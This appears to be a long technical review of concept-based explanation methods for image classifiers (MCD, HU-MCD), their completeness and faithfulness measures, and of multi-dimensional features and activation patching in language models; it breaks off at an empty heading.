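Yeh and colleagues explain why completeness is a property of a set of concepts rather than of each concept. Suppose a model takes several independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output, so the completeness score for those features is 0. Adding the last feature raises the score to 1. A method that ranks concepts by how strongly small changes affect the output, such as TCAV, might find none of these features.

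This score uses real inputs, so covering weights that rarely matter doesn't raise it. It also works when non-linear steps follow the layer. But it depends on the small network trained to rebuild the activations. If that network isn't good enough, the score will be too low. The score can also be too high, possibly even above 1, because the network learns from the true labels and may correct some of the model's mistakes. Vielhaben and colleagues avoid this by computing η directly from the original weights.

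*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of measure, the fidelity error. Like ICE, the method runs the rebuilt activations through the rest of the model. The fidelity error is the typical size (root mean square) of the resulting change in output across a dataset. Measuring it uses real activations and needs neither labels nor a newly trained network. In the four-dimensional example, leaving out the complement changes φ to (2,3,1,0) and the score to 7, so the error for that input is 1.

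When the rest of the model is a weighted sum, the fidelity error is at most the length of w times the typical length of what the reconstruction leaves out. In the example, this limit is √7 × 1, or about 2.65. Kůr and colleagues tested the corresponding limit for all class scores together on a ResNet-50, using 12,500 pictures to fit the concepts and another 12,500 to measure the errors. They tried five methods, including PCA and a sparse autoencoder, but not MCD itself. At the last hidden layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit, because most of what the reconstruction left out lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores.

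They also trained new prediction steps on the concepts to see if these could recover the original outputs better. The error fell by at most about 9%, so in this setting a measure that uses the model's own weights misses little. But when the route from concepts to score is non-linear, their theorem's limit on the error in the summed contributions can be too loose to be useful in practice. With a non-linear decoder and 50 concepts at the last hidden layer, the limit was 1,726, and the actual error was less than 0.4% of that.

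### What the exact sum guarantees

The relevances add up to the score for any set of independent subspaces, whether or not the search found anything, because the complement accounts for whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose the search found only the line through (1,−1,0,0), which is at right angles to w. That concept's relevance is 0, the complement's is 8, and the sum is still exact. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that completeness guarantees a link between the concepts and the model's reasoning, but here it holds even though the only concept contributes nothing to the score. In their framework, Kůr and colleagues likewise treat MCD's completeness as a special case of rebuilding the activation exactly with the complement included.

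So we can use the sum to check that the accounting is correct, but to learn whether the concepts matter, we have to look at how much relevance ends up in the complement. Even then, a large relevance doesn't show that a subspace is one concept. We could divide C₁ into two lines and report two relevances that add up to 4.

The accounting also requires that there be only one way to split a vector among the subspaces, which means the subspaces must be independent. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2015) defines subspaces as independent if the dimension of the space they span together equals the sum of their own dimensions. Three lines in a plane are not independent, even if no two share a direction, because their dimensions add up to three but they span only two dimensions.

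Adding a third concept C₃, the line through (1,0,1,0), to the example shows how this affects an explanation. C₃ shares no direction with C₁ or C₂, but the dimensions of the three concepts add up to four while their combined span has only three. The third coordinate of φ can therefore come from C₂, from C₃ or from any mixture. If C₂ supplies an amount a, the relevances are 4 for C₁, 3a for C₂, 3 − 3a for C₃ and 1 for the complement, which add up to 8 for every a. With a = 1, C₂ gets 3 and C₃ gets 0. With a = 0, C₂ gets 0 and C₃ gets 3. With a = 5, C₂ gets 15 and C₃ gets −12. All of these explanations are complete, but they differ on what the model relied on.

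Vielhaben and colleagues suggest removing any overlap between two subspaces from both and treating it as a separate concept, but this doesn't help here because no two of the subspaces overlap. We can check whether the subspaces are independent by putting all their basis vectors in one matrix and testing whether any vector is a linear combination of the others.

Accurate clustering doesn't prove that the subspaces are independent either. *Exact Subspace Segmentation and Outlier Detection by Low-Rank Representation* (2011) describes 11 subspaces of 20 dimensions each in a space of 200 dimensions. No two of them intersect, but their dimensions add up to 220, so they can't be independent. Spectral clustering can still sort the points accurately. Five concepts of 44 dimensions fit easily into the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50, so dependence is less of a worry there than small angles between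 subspaces, which make the split unstable. The last hidden layer of the Swin transformer that Vielhaben and colleagues used has only 768 dimensions, so 18 concepts of 44 dimensions each could not be independent there.

To interpret η, we also need to know the score expected by chance, which is D/F for a random subspace of D dimensions in a space of F dimensions. If we choose F directions at random, all at right angles to each other, the squares of the projections of w onto them add up to |w|². No direction is favoured, so each accounts for 1/F of this total on average, and D of them account for D/F. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random subspace of 200 dimensions should score about 0.1, and one of 1,024 dimensions should score 0.5.

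### How MCD compared with other methods in 2023

The table gives the full comparison of MCD and PCA, along with two other variants, at η = 0.5. The first three numeric columns are Vielhaben and colleagues' averages for ResNet50v2. The fourth is the product of the first two, and the fifth is that product divided by 2,048.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Mean distance between concepts | Total dimensions | Expected η of a random subspace |
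|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 | about 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD, made orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 | about 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 | about 202 | 0.10 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 | about 147 | 0.07 |

MCD's concepts score about five times what we would expect from random subspaces of the same total size, so they capture something about the classifier. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD gives more concise explanations than PCA because PCA needs 30 times as many concepts, but PCA needs fewer dimensions in total.

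That number is a weak basis for the conclusion, because η depends only on the space that the concepts span together. We could merge all of MCD's concepts into one or split them into 212 single directions, and η would stay at 0.5. We could also group the PCA directions, in order, into blocks of 44. On average, between three and four blocks would reach 0.5, fewer than MCD needs, yet nobody would call an arbitrary block of 44 directions a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that one huge subspace would trivially give the lowest count, so they also report dimensions and distances.

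A user of PCA also has fewer directions to look at than the figure of 146.7 suggests. For golden retrievers, PCA needed 142 directions to reach 0.5, but only one of them contributes noticeably to the score in the picture that Vielhaben and colleagues show. The others mostly cover weights that this picture doesn't use. In the same picture, four of MCD's five concepts have notable relevance. That is a better argument for MCD than the number of directions, because MCD divides up the score, while PCA leaves nearly all of it in one direction. The orthogonal version of MCD also puts nearly all of the score into one concept.

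### Removing concepts from pictures

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested whether the classifier relies on the regions that a method marks as relevant. They assigned each location in a picture to the concept most active there, or to the complement. Then they removed the concepts' regions one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and filled the holes with an algorithm that continues the surrounding image, because grey patches would have given the model pictures unlike any it was trained on. If a method has found what the model relies on, accuracy should drop quickly as the removed area grows. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, since the methods produce regions of different sizes.

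With PCA and orthogonal MCD, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, which suggests that these methods had put everything useful into one region. Accuracy fell more steeply with standard MCD than with k-means or ACE, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that standard MCD's concepts are the most faithful.

They point out that a method that marks the whole object as a single concept would get the steepest possible drop in this test and explain nothing. They therefore treat a drop that ends after one concept as a failure, so the ranking depends on both the curves and a judgement about what makes an explanation useful. ACE was also at a disadvantage. It has no relevance scores for individual pictures, so they removed its concepts in the same order for every picture in a class.

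Removing the pixels of a wheel also removes any other concept that was active in the same place, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a single concept. It is decent evidence that MCD finds important parts of the picture in a sensible order, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses each subspace as a unit. Showing that would require intervening on the activations themselves.

### Comparing classifiers

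Vielhaben and colleagues also used η to compare three classifiers. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for the Swin transformer and 0.49 for ResNet50v2. The two ResNets have the same architecture but were trained differently. Across the ten classes, ResNet50v2 scored lower with 30 concepts than the original did with three, although 30 concepts cover far more dimensions. A low η doesn't mean that a classifier is worse, since ResNet50v2 was the more accurate of the two ResNets on these classes, at 84% compared with 80%.

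The difference between the ResNets is too large for dimension alone to explain. The Swin transformer is harder to compare because its space is smaller. A random 212-dimensional subspace has an expected score of 0.28 there, but only 0.10 in a ResNet-50.

Vielhaben and colleagues take the low score to mean that ResNet50v2 has a richer feature space, with more for the concepts to cover. That is plausible, but a low η could also mean that flat subspaces, or this way of finding them, suit the model poorly. Their descriptions of the concepts don't settle the matter because they are inconsistent. One passage describes the original ResNet-50's concepts as narrower, listing the car's body, windows, roof and wheels and the street, while the summary describes ResNet50v2's concepts as the narrower ones. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues,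 2025) also reports completeness values, for a version of MCD that starts from image segments.

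## What changes when the search starts from image segments?

Human-Understandable MCD (HU-MCD), which Grobrügge and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2025, keeps MCD's subspaces but clusters activations from image segments instead of grid locations. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, MCD's grid in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 locations, so each one represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. Enlarging this grid gives blocky regions that cut across the edges of objects. HU-MCD divides the picture along those edges and computes one activation for each segment. It aims to find concepts that people can recognise more easily, and the main dispute is whether those concepts still accurately reflect the model.

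### From segments to subspaces

Grobrügge and colleagues divide 400 training pictures of a class into segments using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate neural network that outlines objects and their parts. They keep the finest division SAM produces and ignore segments that cover less than 1% of the picture. They pass each remaining segment through the classifier, with the rest of the picture masked, and collect the activations from the last hidden layer. Sparse subspace clustering then groups these activations, and PCA finds a basis for each group, as in MCD.

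The number of clusters is the average number of segments per picture in the class, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. A cluster counts as a concept only if it has more than 50 segments.

Earlier methods used a fixed number of concepts, such as 10 in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT. The new rule adapts to the class by using as many clusters as an average picture has segments, so the average cluster contains 400 segments, or one per picture. This number would be exactly right if every picture showed every concept once. Repeated concepts, such as the two wheels often visible in a picture of a police van, push the number of clusters above the number of concepts, while concepts that appear in only some of the pictures push it below.

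To explain a new picture, HU-MCD segments it, computes an activation for each segment, and assigns the segment to the concept most active in it. The segments that express a concept most strongly serve as its prototypes. For the class "tailed frog", one concept's prototypes showed human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs up for the camera. The concept's relevance can show whether the classifier uses hands as evidence for a frog.

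Starting from segments also changes what the exact sum means. MCD's local relevances average out to the class score because they all come from one pass through the network. HU-MCD runs each segment through the network separately, so a segment's relevances add up to the score the network gives that segment alone. These scores need not add up to the score for the whole picture. We can still split the activation of the whole picture among HU-MCD's subspaces, and that sum is exact, but it doesn't show how much each segment contributed.

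### Showing a network only part of a picture

A convolutional network takes a full rectangle of pixels as input, so something has to fill the space around a segment. ACE fills it with grey after cropping the segment and enlarging it to the network's input size, which loses the segment's original size and proportions. An algorithm that fills the space with realistic image content may redraw what we masked, such as a dog's snout.

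*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) explains that plain colours can mislead a network too. If we mask many small squares of a photograph, a ResNet becomes more likely to classify it as a maze or a crossword puzzle. The shape of a masked region can also be a clue, since a region shaped like sunglasses suggests sunglasses.

Their solution, layer masking, sends a mask through the network alongside the picture. The mask is 1 at visible locations and 0 at hidden ones. For a convolution over k × k windows, the steps are as follows.

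1. Set the hidden locations to zero. Then fill those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat this until the filled border is k locations wide.
2. Apply the convolution.
3. Mark a location in the output as visible if any location in its window was visible.

The border matters because many convolutions detect edges. Suppose a row of visible values is 5, 5, 5, with hidden locations to the right. A filter subtracts each location's left neighbour from its right neighbour. If the hidden locations contain zeros, the result at the last visible location is 0 − 5 = −5, which indicates an edge that isn't in the picture. If the border is filled in, the right neighbour is also 5 and the result is 0.

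At the end, the network normally averages over all locations, which would make a small segment look weak. Layer masking averages over the visible locations only. If 4 of 49 locations are visible and their values add up to 8, the average is 2 instead of 0.16.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on a ResNet-50 by hiding more and more 16 × 16-pixel squares in random order. Averaged over all amounts of masking, accuracy was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones. The advantage was smaller for irregular segments, which are closer to what SAM produces. With one segmentation algorithm, accuracy was 55% with layer masking and 46% with grey.

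The advantage of layer masking also depends on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 that had seen grey patches during training did about as well with them as with layer masking on average, though the shape of the removed region could still affect its predictions. Grobrügge and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from timm, a software library whose newer weights were trained with the same recipe. If they used those weights, layer masking helped less in their experiments than the figures above suggest.

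HU-MCD also changes layer masking in two ways, because SAM's segments closely follow the outlines of objects. The first convolution in a ResNet-50 uses 7 × 7 pixel windows. Filling a border that wide around a tightly cut tyre would surround it with more of its own colour and hide its shape. So HU-MCD gives the first convolution the whole picture and starts masking after it. A window centred on the edge of the tyre can then reach three pixels beyond it, which is enough to show where the tyre ends.

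When the segment is a background with an object cut out of it, the same narrow strip would reveal the object's outline. HU-MCD therefore shrinks segments by the width of the window if they cover more than 25% of the picture. The rule depends only on size, so a dog that fills a third of the picture loses its outer rim, and a background that covers 20% can still reveal an outline. Grobrügge and colleagues call this strategy pragmatic but not flawless.

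### Deleting and inserting concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether HU-MCD finds the concepts the classifier relies on, using 500 pictures, 50 from each of the ten ImageNet classes in the MCD experiments. They ran the same kind of deletion test and added an insertion test, which starts with everything masked and reveals the most relevant concepts first. Accuracy should rise quickly if the classifier relies on those concepts.

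They ranked HU-MCD's concepts in each picture by the average relevance of their segments, and ACE's concepts by TCAV score. They left out the segments that best matched the orthogonal complement, and removed or revealed only concepts present in at least 75% of the pictures.

HU-MCD outperformed both MCD and ACE in the deletion test. It also did better in the insertion test, but by a smaller margin, and MCD matched it at some points on the curve. ACE did little better than a random baseline on that test.

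In a separate experiment, Grobrügge and colleagues replaced layer masking with a grey fill. One version left each segment at its original size and position, and the other cropped and enlarged it as ACE does. Both did worse than layer masking, by about the same amount. The researchers had expected the first version to do worse than the second, because a small segment at its original size is surrounded by a lot of grey. They conclude that changing a segment's scale and proportions also does damage. This is good evidence for layer masking, but all three versions used SAM's segments, so the experiment doesn't show that starting from segments makes the concepts more faithful.

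### How far do the tests depend on the masks?

Both tests plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, so the outline of a concept affects its curve. Suppose a classifier recognises vans only by their wheels, which fill 10% of the picture, and two methods both rank the wheel concept first. Accuracy collapses once 10% of the pixels are gone if a method outlines the wheels exactly, but only at 20% if it marks them with coarse blocks that cover 20% of the picture. The first method gets a steeper curve only because its outline is tighter. SAM's precise outlines can give HU-MCD this kind of advantage over MCD even where both find the same concepts.

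The curves may also depend on how each method fills the holes. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025), the original papers used grey patches for ACE, a fill that continues the surrounding image for MCD, and masking for HU-MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD but didn't say whether this included the fill.

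If it did, the comparison is uneven. Grey patches can lower accuracy by themselves, which would help ACE in the deletion test and hurt it in the insertion test, where the picture starts entirely grey. A realistic fill would make MCD's deletion curve fall more slowly. In an insertion test, the fill would have to generate most of the picture, and Vielhaben and colleagues had avoided that test because the results would look too unlike real photographs.

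A fairer test would give every method the same segments and the same fill, so that the methods differ only in how they group and rank the segments. It should also include HU-MCD's segments in random order, to show how much of the curve comes from SAM alone. The published plots have a random baseline, but Grobrügge and colleagues don't describe how they built it.

Kumar and Ahuja go further and reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered pictures may be so unusual that we learn little about the model's normal behaviour from its response to them. I think the second objection is weaker for layer masking than for grey patches, because layer masking was designed to avoid unusual inputs, but the first applies to both.

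### Measures that don't remove anything

The completeness score η avoids these problems because it depends only on the classifier's weights and the subspaces. For HU-MCD it ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, with an average of 0.70. This is higher than the 0.5 in the MCD experiments, but the difference may partly reflect the number of concepts, since HU-MCD had 14.4 clusters per class on average, while MCD had 4.8 concepts.

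Grobrügge and colleagues report the number of clusters but not how many dimensions each one has, so we can't work out how much of the score is due to chance. If every concept had 44 dimensions, as in MCD, 11 concepts would have 484 dimensions in total and 20 would have 880. Random subspaces of those sizes would score about 0.24 and 0.43. η was lowest for the class with the fewest clusters and highest for the class with the most, so the total number of dimensions probably explains some of the variation.

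Kumar and Ahuja propose a different measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which uses real activations. It adds up the contributions of the concepts in an explanation to predict the score for each class, then compares these predictions with the model's actual scores for all classes, including those the model didn't choose. One version of the error is the average difference between the scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

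The test of SURF started with a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own weights, and randomised it in two steps. SURF's errors increased, as they should. The measure from the ICE paper still gave a perfect result when the importance of each concept was random, because it ignores importance. One version of Yeh and colleagues' measure did even worse, reproducing the model's top prediction 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 98% for the fully random one.

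Kumar and Ahuja then compared several methods on a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of objects. Each method found five concepts per class, except the sparse autoencoder, which learned the same total number from all classes together.

| Method | Average error in scores | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 |
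| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 |

They conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the model. HU-MCD beat MCD here, but MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD when they increased the number of concepts. They could test HU-MCD on only one network, because layer masking requires changes to the architecture.

SURF leaves out the orthogonal complement because it can't be shown to a user as a concept. For MCD and HU-MCD, the error in a class score is therefore the size of the complement's relevance. So SURF, like η, depends only on the space that the concepts span together, and adding dimensions tends to reduce the error. Kumar and Ahuja gave both methods the same number of subspaces but not the same number of dimensions, so HU-MCD may have done better with five concepts only because its subspaces were larger.

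SURF is also a harsh test for methods that search one class at a time. These methods find the concepts for pianos in pictures of pianos, but SURF uses those concepts to predict the piano score for all pictures. Kumar and Ahuja give this mismatch as one reason for the large errors. A low SURF error would be good evidence that the concepts cover what the classifier uses, but a high error doesn't show that they explain pictures of their own class badly.

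### Does segmentation make a model look too understandable?

HU-MCD could make a model look more interpretable than it is, a risk that Vielhaben and colleagues had tried to avoid. They had also criticised ACE for choosing segments independently of the model, because such segments may not correspond to anything the model represents. The same criticism applies to HU-MCD, whose segments come from SAM. SAM learned from outlines that people had annotated, and Grobrügge and colleagues credit it with making the concepts easier to tell apart in their user study.

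The argument for HU-MCD is that SAM only proposes the segments, while the clustering uses the classifier's own activations. The clustering should therefore group segments that the classifier represents in similar ways, and the resulting concepts do well in the deletion tests.

This answers part of the objection, but the clustering can only group what SAM has cut out. Suppose a classifier recognises container ships by the line where the hull meets the water. SAM would probably put the hull in one segment and the water in another. HU-MCD would then have trouble finding the concept, while MCD might find it because its patches can include both sides of the line.

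*ConceptScope* (2025), which finds concepts with sparse autoencoders, makes a related criticism. It describes HU-MCD's concepts as coarse, with examples such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and argues that HU-MCD struggles with textures, colours and types of object. ConceptScope's own sparse autoencoder separated commercial airplanes from military aircraft, and landing from flying. The criticism comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it overlooks the possibility that a coarse subspace contains the finer distinctions. If "airplane" has 40 dimensions, commercial and military aircraft may lie in different parts of it, and a row of the most active segments wouldn't show this.

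Another concern is that HU-MCD processes each segment in isolation. In an ordinary picture, the activation at a wheel's location also depends on the van around it, because later layers combine information from a wide area. HU-MCD computes the wheel's activation with almost everything else hidden. This reduces a problem with MCD, where one patch can mix a wheel with a strip of livery, but the resulting subspaces describe how the classifier responds to isolated parts, which may differ from how it represents them in whole pictures.

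Kumar and Ahuja used HU-MCD's subspaces to predict the scores for whole pictures, so their results give some indication of how much this matters. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD's subspaces worked at least as well as MCD's. With more concepts, MCD's worked better, possibly because isolated segments lack some of the structure in whole pictures, though a difference in dimensions could also explain it. We could test directly whether isolating the segments changes the subspaces by computing activations for the same segments with and without their surroundings, clustering both sets, and measuring the Grassmann distance between matching subspaces.

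The two teams also disagree about what to do with concepts that make no sense to people. Grobrügge and colleagues list them as a limitation and suggest that better settings might help, but acknowledge that some may arise because the model's measure of similarity differs from people's. Such concepts would be accurate findings about the model, and adjusting the settings until they disappear would make the explanation less faithful.

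## How can one tell that a feature needs several dimensions and that the model uses them?

MCD keeps as many dimensions for each concept as its variance threshold allows, without checking whether they belong together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues define what it means for a concept to be indivisible, search two language models for examples, and test whether models use them in calculations. Like most researchers who study language models, they say "feature" instead of "concept".

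### Features that come apart and features that don't

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if there is some way to rotate and shift its coordinates in its subspace, and split them into two groups, that either makes the groups independent or shows that the feature is a mixture of things that never occur together.

Two variables a and b are independent when p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which means that knowing a doesn't help us predict b. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place always appear together, but if knowing one doesn't help us predict the other, there is little reason to count them as one feature.

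In a mixture, b is zero for some fraction of the inputs, and the other inputs never produce the same values as this fraction does. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis and each text activated only one axis. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift separates it in either way.

The definition depends only on how often each value occurs, not on what the values mean. We can always rotate normally distributed points so that their coordinates are independent. A feature with that distribution therefore counts as reducible even if the model always uses its dimensions together.

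### Two scores

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. A low score means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent.

Suppose a feature takes the values (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1) equally often. Knowing the first coordinate doesn't help predict the second, so S = 0. If we rotate the points by 45 degrees, they lie at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41), and the coordinates share 1 bit of information, because a nonzero value in one means the other is zero. Taking the minimum over rotations prevents an unlucky choice of axes from making a separable feature look irreducible. For the seven days of the week, equally likely and placed on a circle, no rotation brings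 the score below 1.95 bits.

The mixture index is the largest share of activations f that satisfy

|v·f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v·f + c)

for any choice of v and c. In a plane, this amounts to looking for a narrow band that contains as many points as possible. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If six out of ten activations lie on the horizontal axis and four on the vertical axis, a band along the horizontal axis catches six, and the score is 0.6. That suggests two features that take turns.

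Seven weekdays spaced evenly on a circle score 0.29, because no band this narrow contains more than two of them. A continuous ring scores about 0.22. In tests on artificial data, Engels and colleagues took a score of 0.18 as a sign that a feature was not a mixture and 0.26 as a sign that it probably was. By that standard, the seven weekdays would probably be classed as a mixture, so the scores are more useful for ranking candidates than for accepting or rejecting them.

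### Searching for circles

The search starts from the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE tends to represent a circle with many atoms spread around it, because if it used only two, both would have to be active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Each atom points in nearly the same direction as its neighbours, so grouping atoms by direction should put all of the circle's atoms together.

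For each group, Engels and colleagues rebuild the activations from that group's atoms alone, leaving out inputs on which none of those atoms is active. They apply PCA to the result, compute both scores for pairs of neighbouring components, and average each score over the pairs, so the test never covers more than two dimensions at a time.

Researchers sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. Three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. When all the groups were ranked by S × (1 − M), where S is the separability index and M is the mixture index, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th, so the ranking narrows the search but doesn't replace inspection.

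In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers found about 2,700 groups and looked at some 2,000 of them. Days and months formed circles again, with "winter" between December and January, but no other group was clearly irreducible. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone than a ring.

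Engels and colleagues found only three kinds of circle. They don't know whether they failed to recognise other features, whether most multi-dimensional features have more than two dimensions, or whether such features are rare. Their clustering may also miss some, since Bhalla and colleagues found that having similar directions is not always enough to identify the atoms that share a manifold.

### Is a circle just two linear features?

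*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns one number to each text. By this definition, the cosine and sine of the weekday's angle are two features, each with its own direction, so the circle fits the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues partly agree. They call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and deny only that one dimension is enough.

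The circle can be described as two features, but that leaves out how closely their values are tied. On the axes used earlier for the weekdays, the first coordinate takes four values and the second takes seven, yet only seven of the 28 possible combinations occur. The axes are also arbitrary, since any other pair at right angles describes the plane equally well.

Arithmetic gives a better reason to keep the two coordinates together. If a day has angle α and we move forward by an angle β, the first coordinate of the answer is

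cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For two days after Tuesday, the formula gives a first coordinate of 0.623 × (−0.223) − 0.782 × 0.975 = −0.901, which is correct for Thursday. Sunday has the same first coordinate as Tuesday, but its second is −0.782, so for two days after Sunday the formula gives 0.623, which is correct for Tuesday. Calculating even one coordinate of the answer therefore requires both coordinates of the starting day. If a model adds days this way, it uses the two dimensions together.

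### Changing the day inside a model

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", for every weekday and durations of one to seven days, and similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although its activations contain circles for both weekdays and months. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

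To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers applied activation patching, which replaces part of an activation and measures how the output changes. They took the activation at the word for the day, reduced it to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to an ideal circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer. Trying every replacement gave 294 cases for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

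In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the question. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score (logit) ended up 2.58 above the original answer's on average, which made the new answer about 13 (e^2.58) times as likely.

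With the plane from the SAE search, the difference was 2.01, which means one answer was about 7 times as likely as the other. That plane also worked two layers earlier, with a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 made the two answers only about equally likely at that earlier layer. The SAE search did not use the weekday questions, so this is good evidence that it found something the model uses.

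These results show that the plane is enough to set the day, but not how the model reads the plane. In layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. We would expect this if the model reads an angle, but also if it uses seven separate linear detectors, one for each day, because moving straight out from the centre strengthens all of them in proportion and doesn't change which one is strongest.

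The researchers also took activations from layer 25 of Mistral, at the end of the question, and subtracted everything they could explain by adding a contribution from the day to a contribution from the number of days. In what remained, the answers formed a clear circle. This is a clue that the model multiplies coordinates, as the formula above does, because simple addition would not leave such a remainder.

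### Helices and other curves

Language models seem to do ordinary addition in a similar way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that the models represent numbers on a helix. Because a helix circles while moving along a line, it can record both where a number falls in a repeating cycle and how large it is.

To add a and b, the feed-forward parts (MLPs) of layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one for a + b, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. In some layers, the a + b helix, with only nine parameters, fits the activations better than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models add angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. The inference is plausible but not certain, because a helix for the answer doesn't show how the model computed it. Small networks trained on modular addition can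 also use their circles in another way, known as the "pizza" algorithm.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes an explanation for such shapes. It treats a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assumes that the model gives each value its own direction, which changes without jumps as the value changes. The representation must then have the same basic form as the feature, which would explain the curves and loops. If the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values also depends only on the distance between those values, distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values.

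GPT-2 small's representations of twentieth-century years fit this account well. Modell and colleagues ordered the years by position along the curve and compared this order with calendar order. The two rank correlations were 0.97 and over 0.99.

Modell and colleagues suggest why a curve may bend into extra dimensions. A model can make a number z readable by a single projection by placing it on an arc in a plane. If later layers also need to read z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ by projection, the curve must bend through p + 2 dimensions. How many dimensions a concept needs therefore depends partly on what the model computes from it. Modell and colleagues also plotted Mistral's representations of the weekdays in three dimensions and found that the ring bends into the third, which Engels and colleagues' two-dimensional plots could not show.

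The order and shape of a curve don't show whether the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether it does by gradually moving activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network's output usually changes smoothly between two nearby activations. A longer path, say from cold to hot, would be more convincing if it produced the words for intermediate temperatures in the right order.

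### When patching misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to illustrate a weakness of patching experiments. The network copies its input x by computing three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adding 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

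If the network receives the input 1 and we patch in the hidden values for the input 5, but only along the direction (1,1,0)/√2, the hidden values change from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks completely successful, but it doesn't change the third value, which normally determines the output. Instead, it uses variation in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

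Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found attention heads that signal the position of the repeated name and others that read this signal, but no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between them.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They also tried the gradient, the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that read the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so 0% means no change and anything above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

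| Direction | Patched | Patched without its disconnected part | Whole component patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8, from DAS | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, from DAS | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, from the gradient | 111.5% | 106.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the rest of the model can't read eliminates most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP even makes the right name slightly more likely. The directions in the residual stream lose little of their effect under the same test, and other checks link them to the heads that write and read the signal. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, so adding dimensions doesn't solve the problem.

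### The reply

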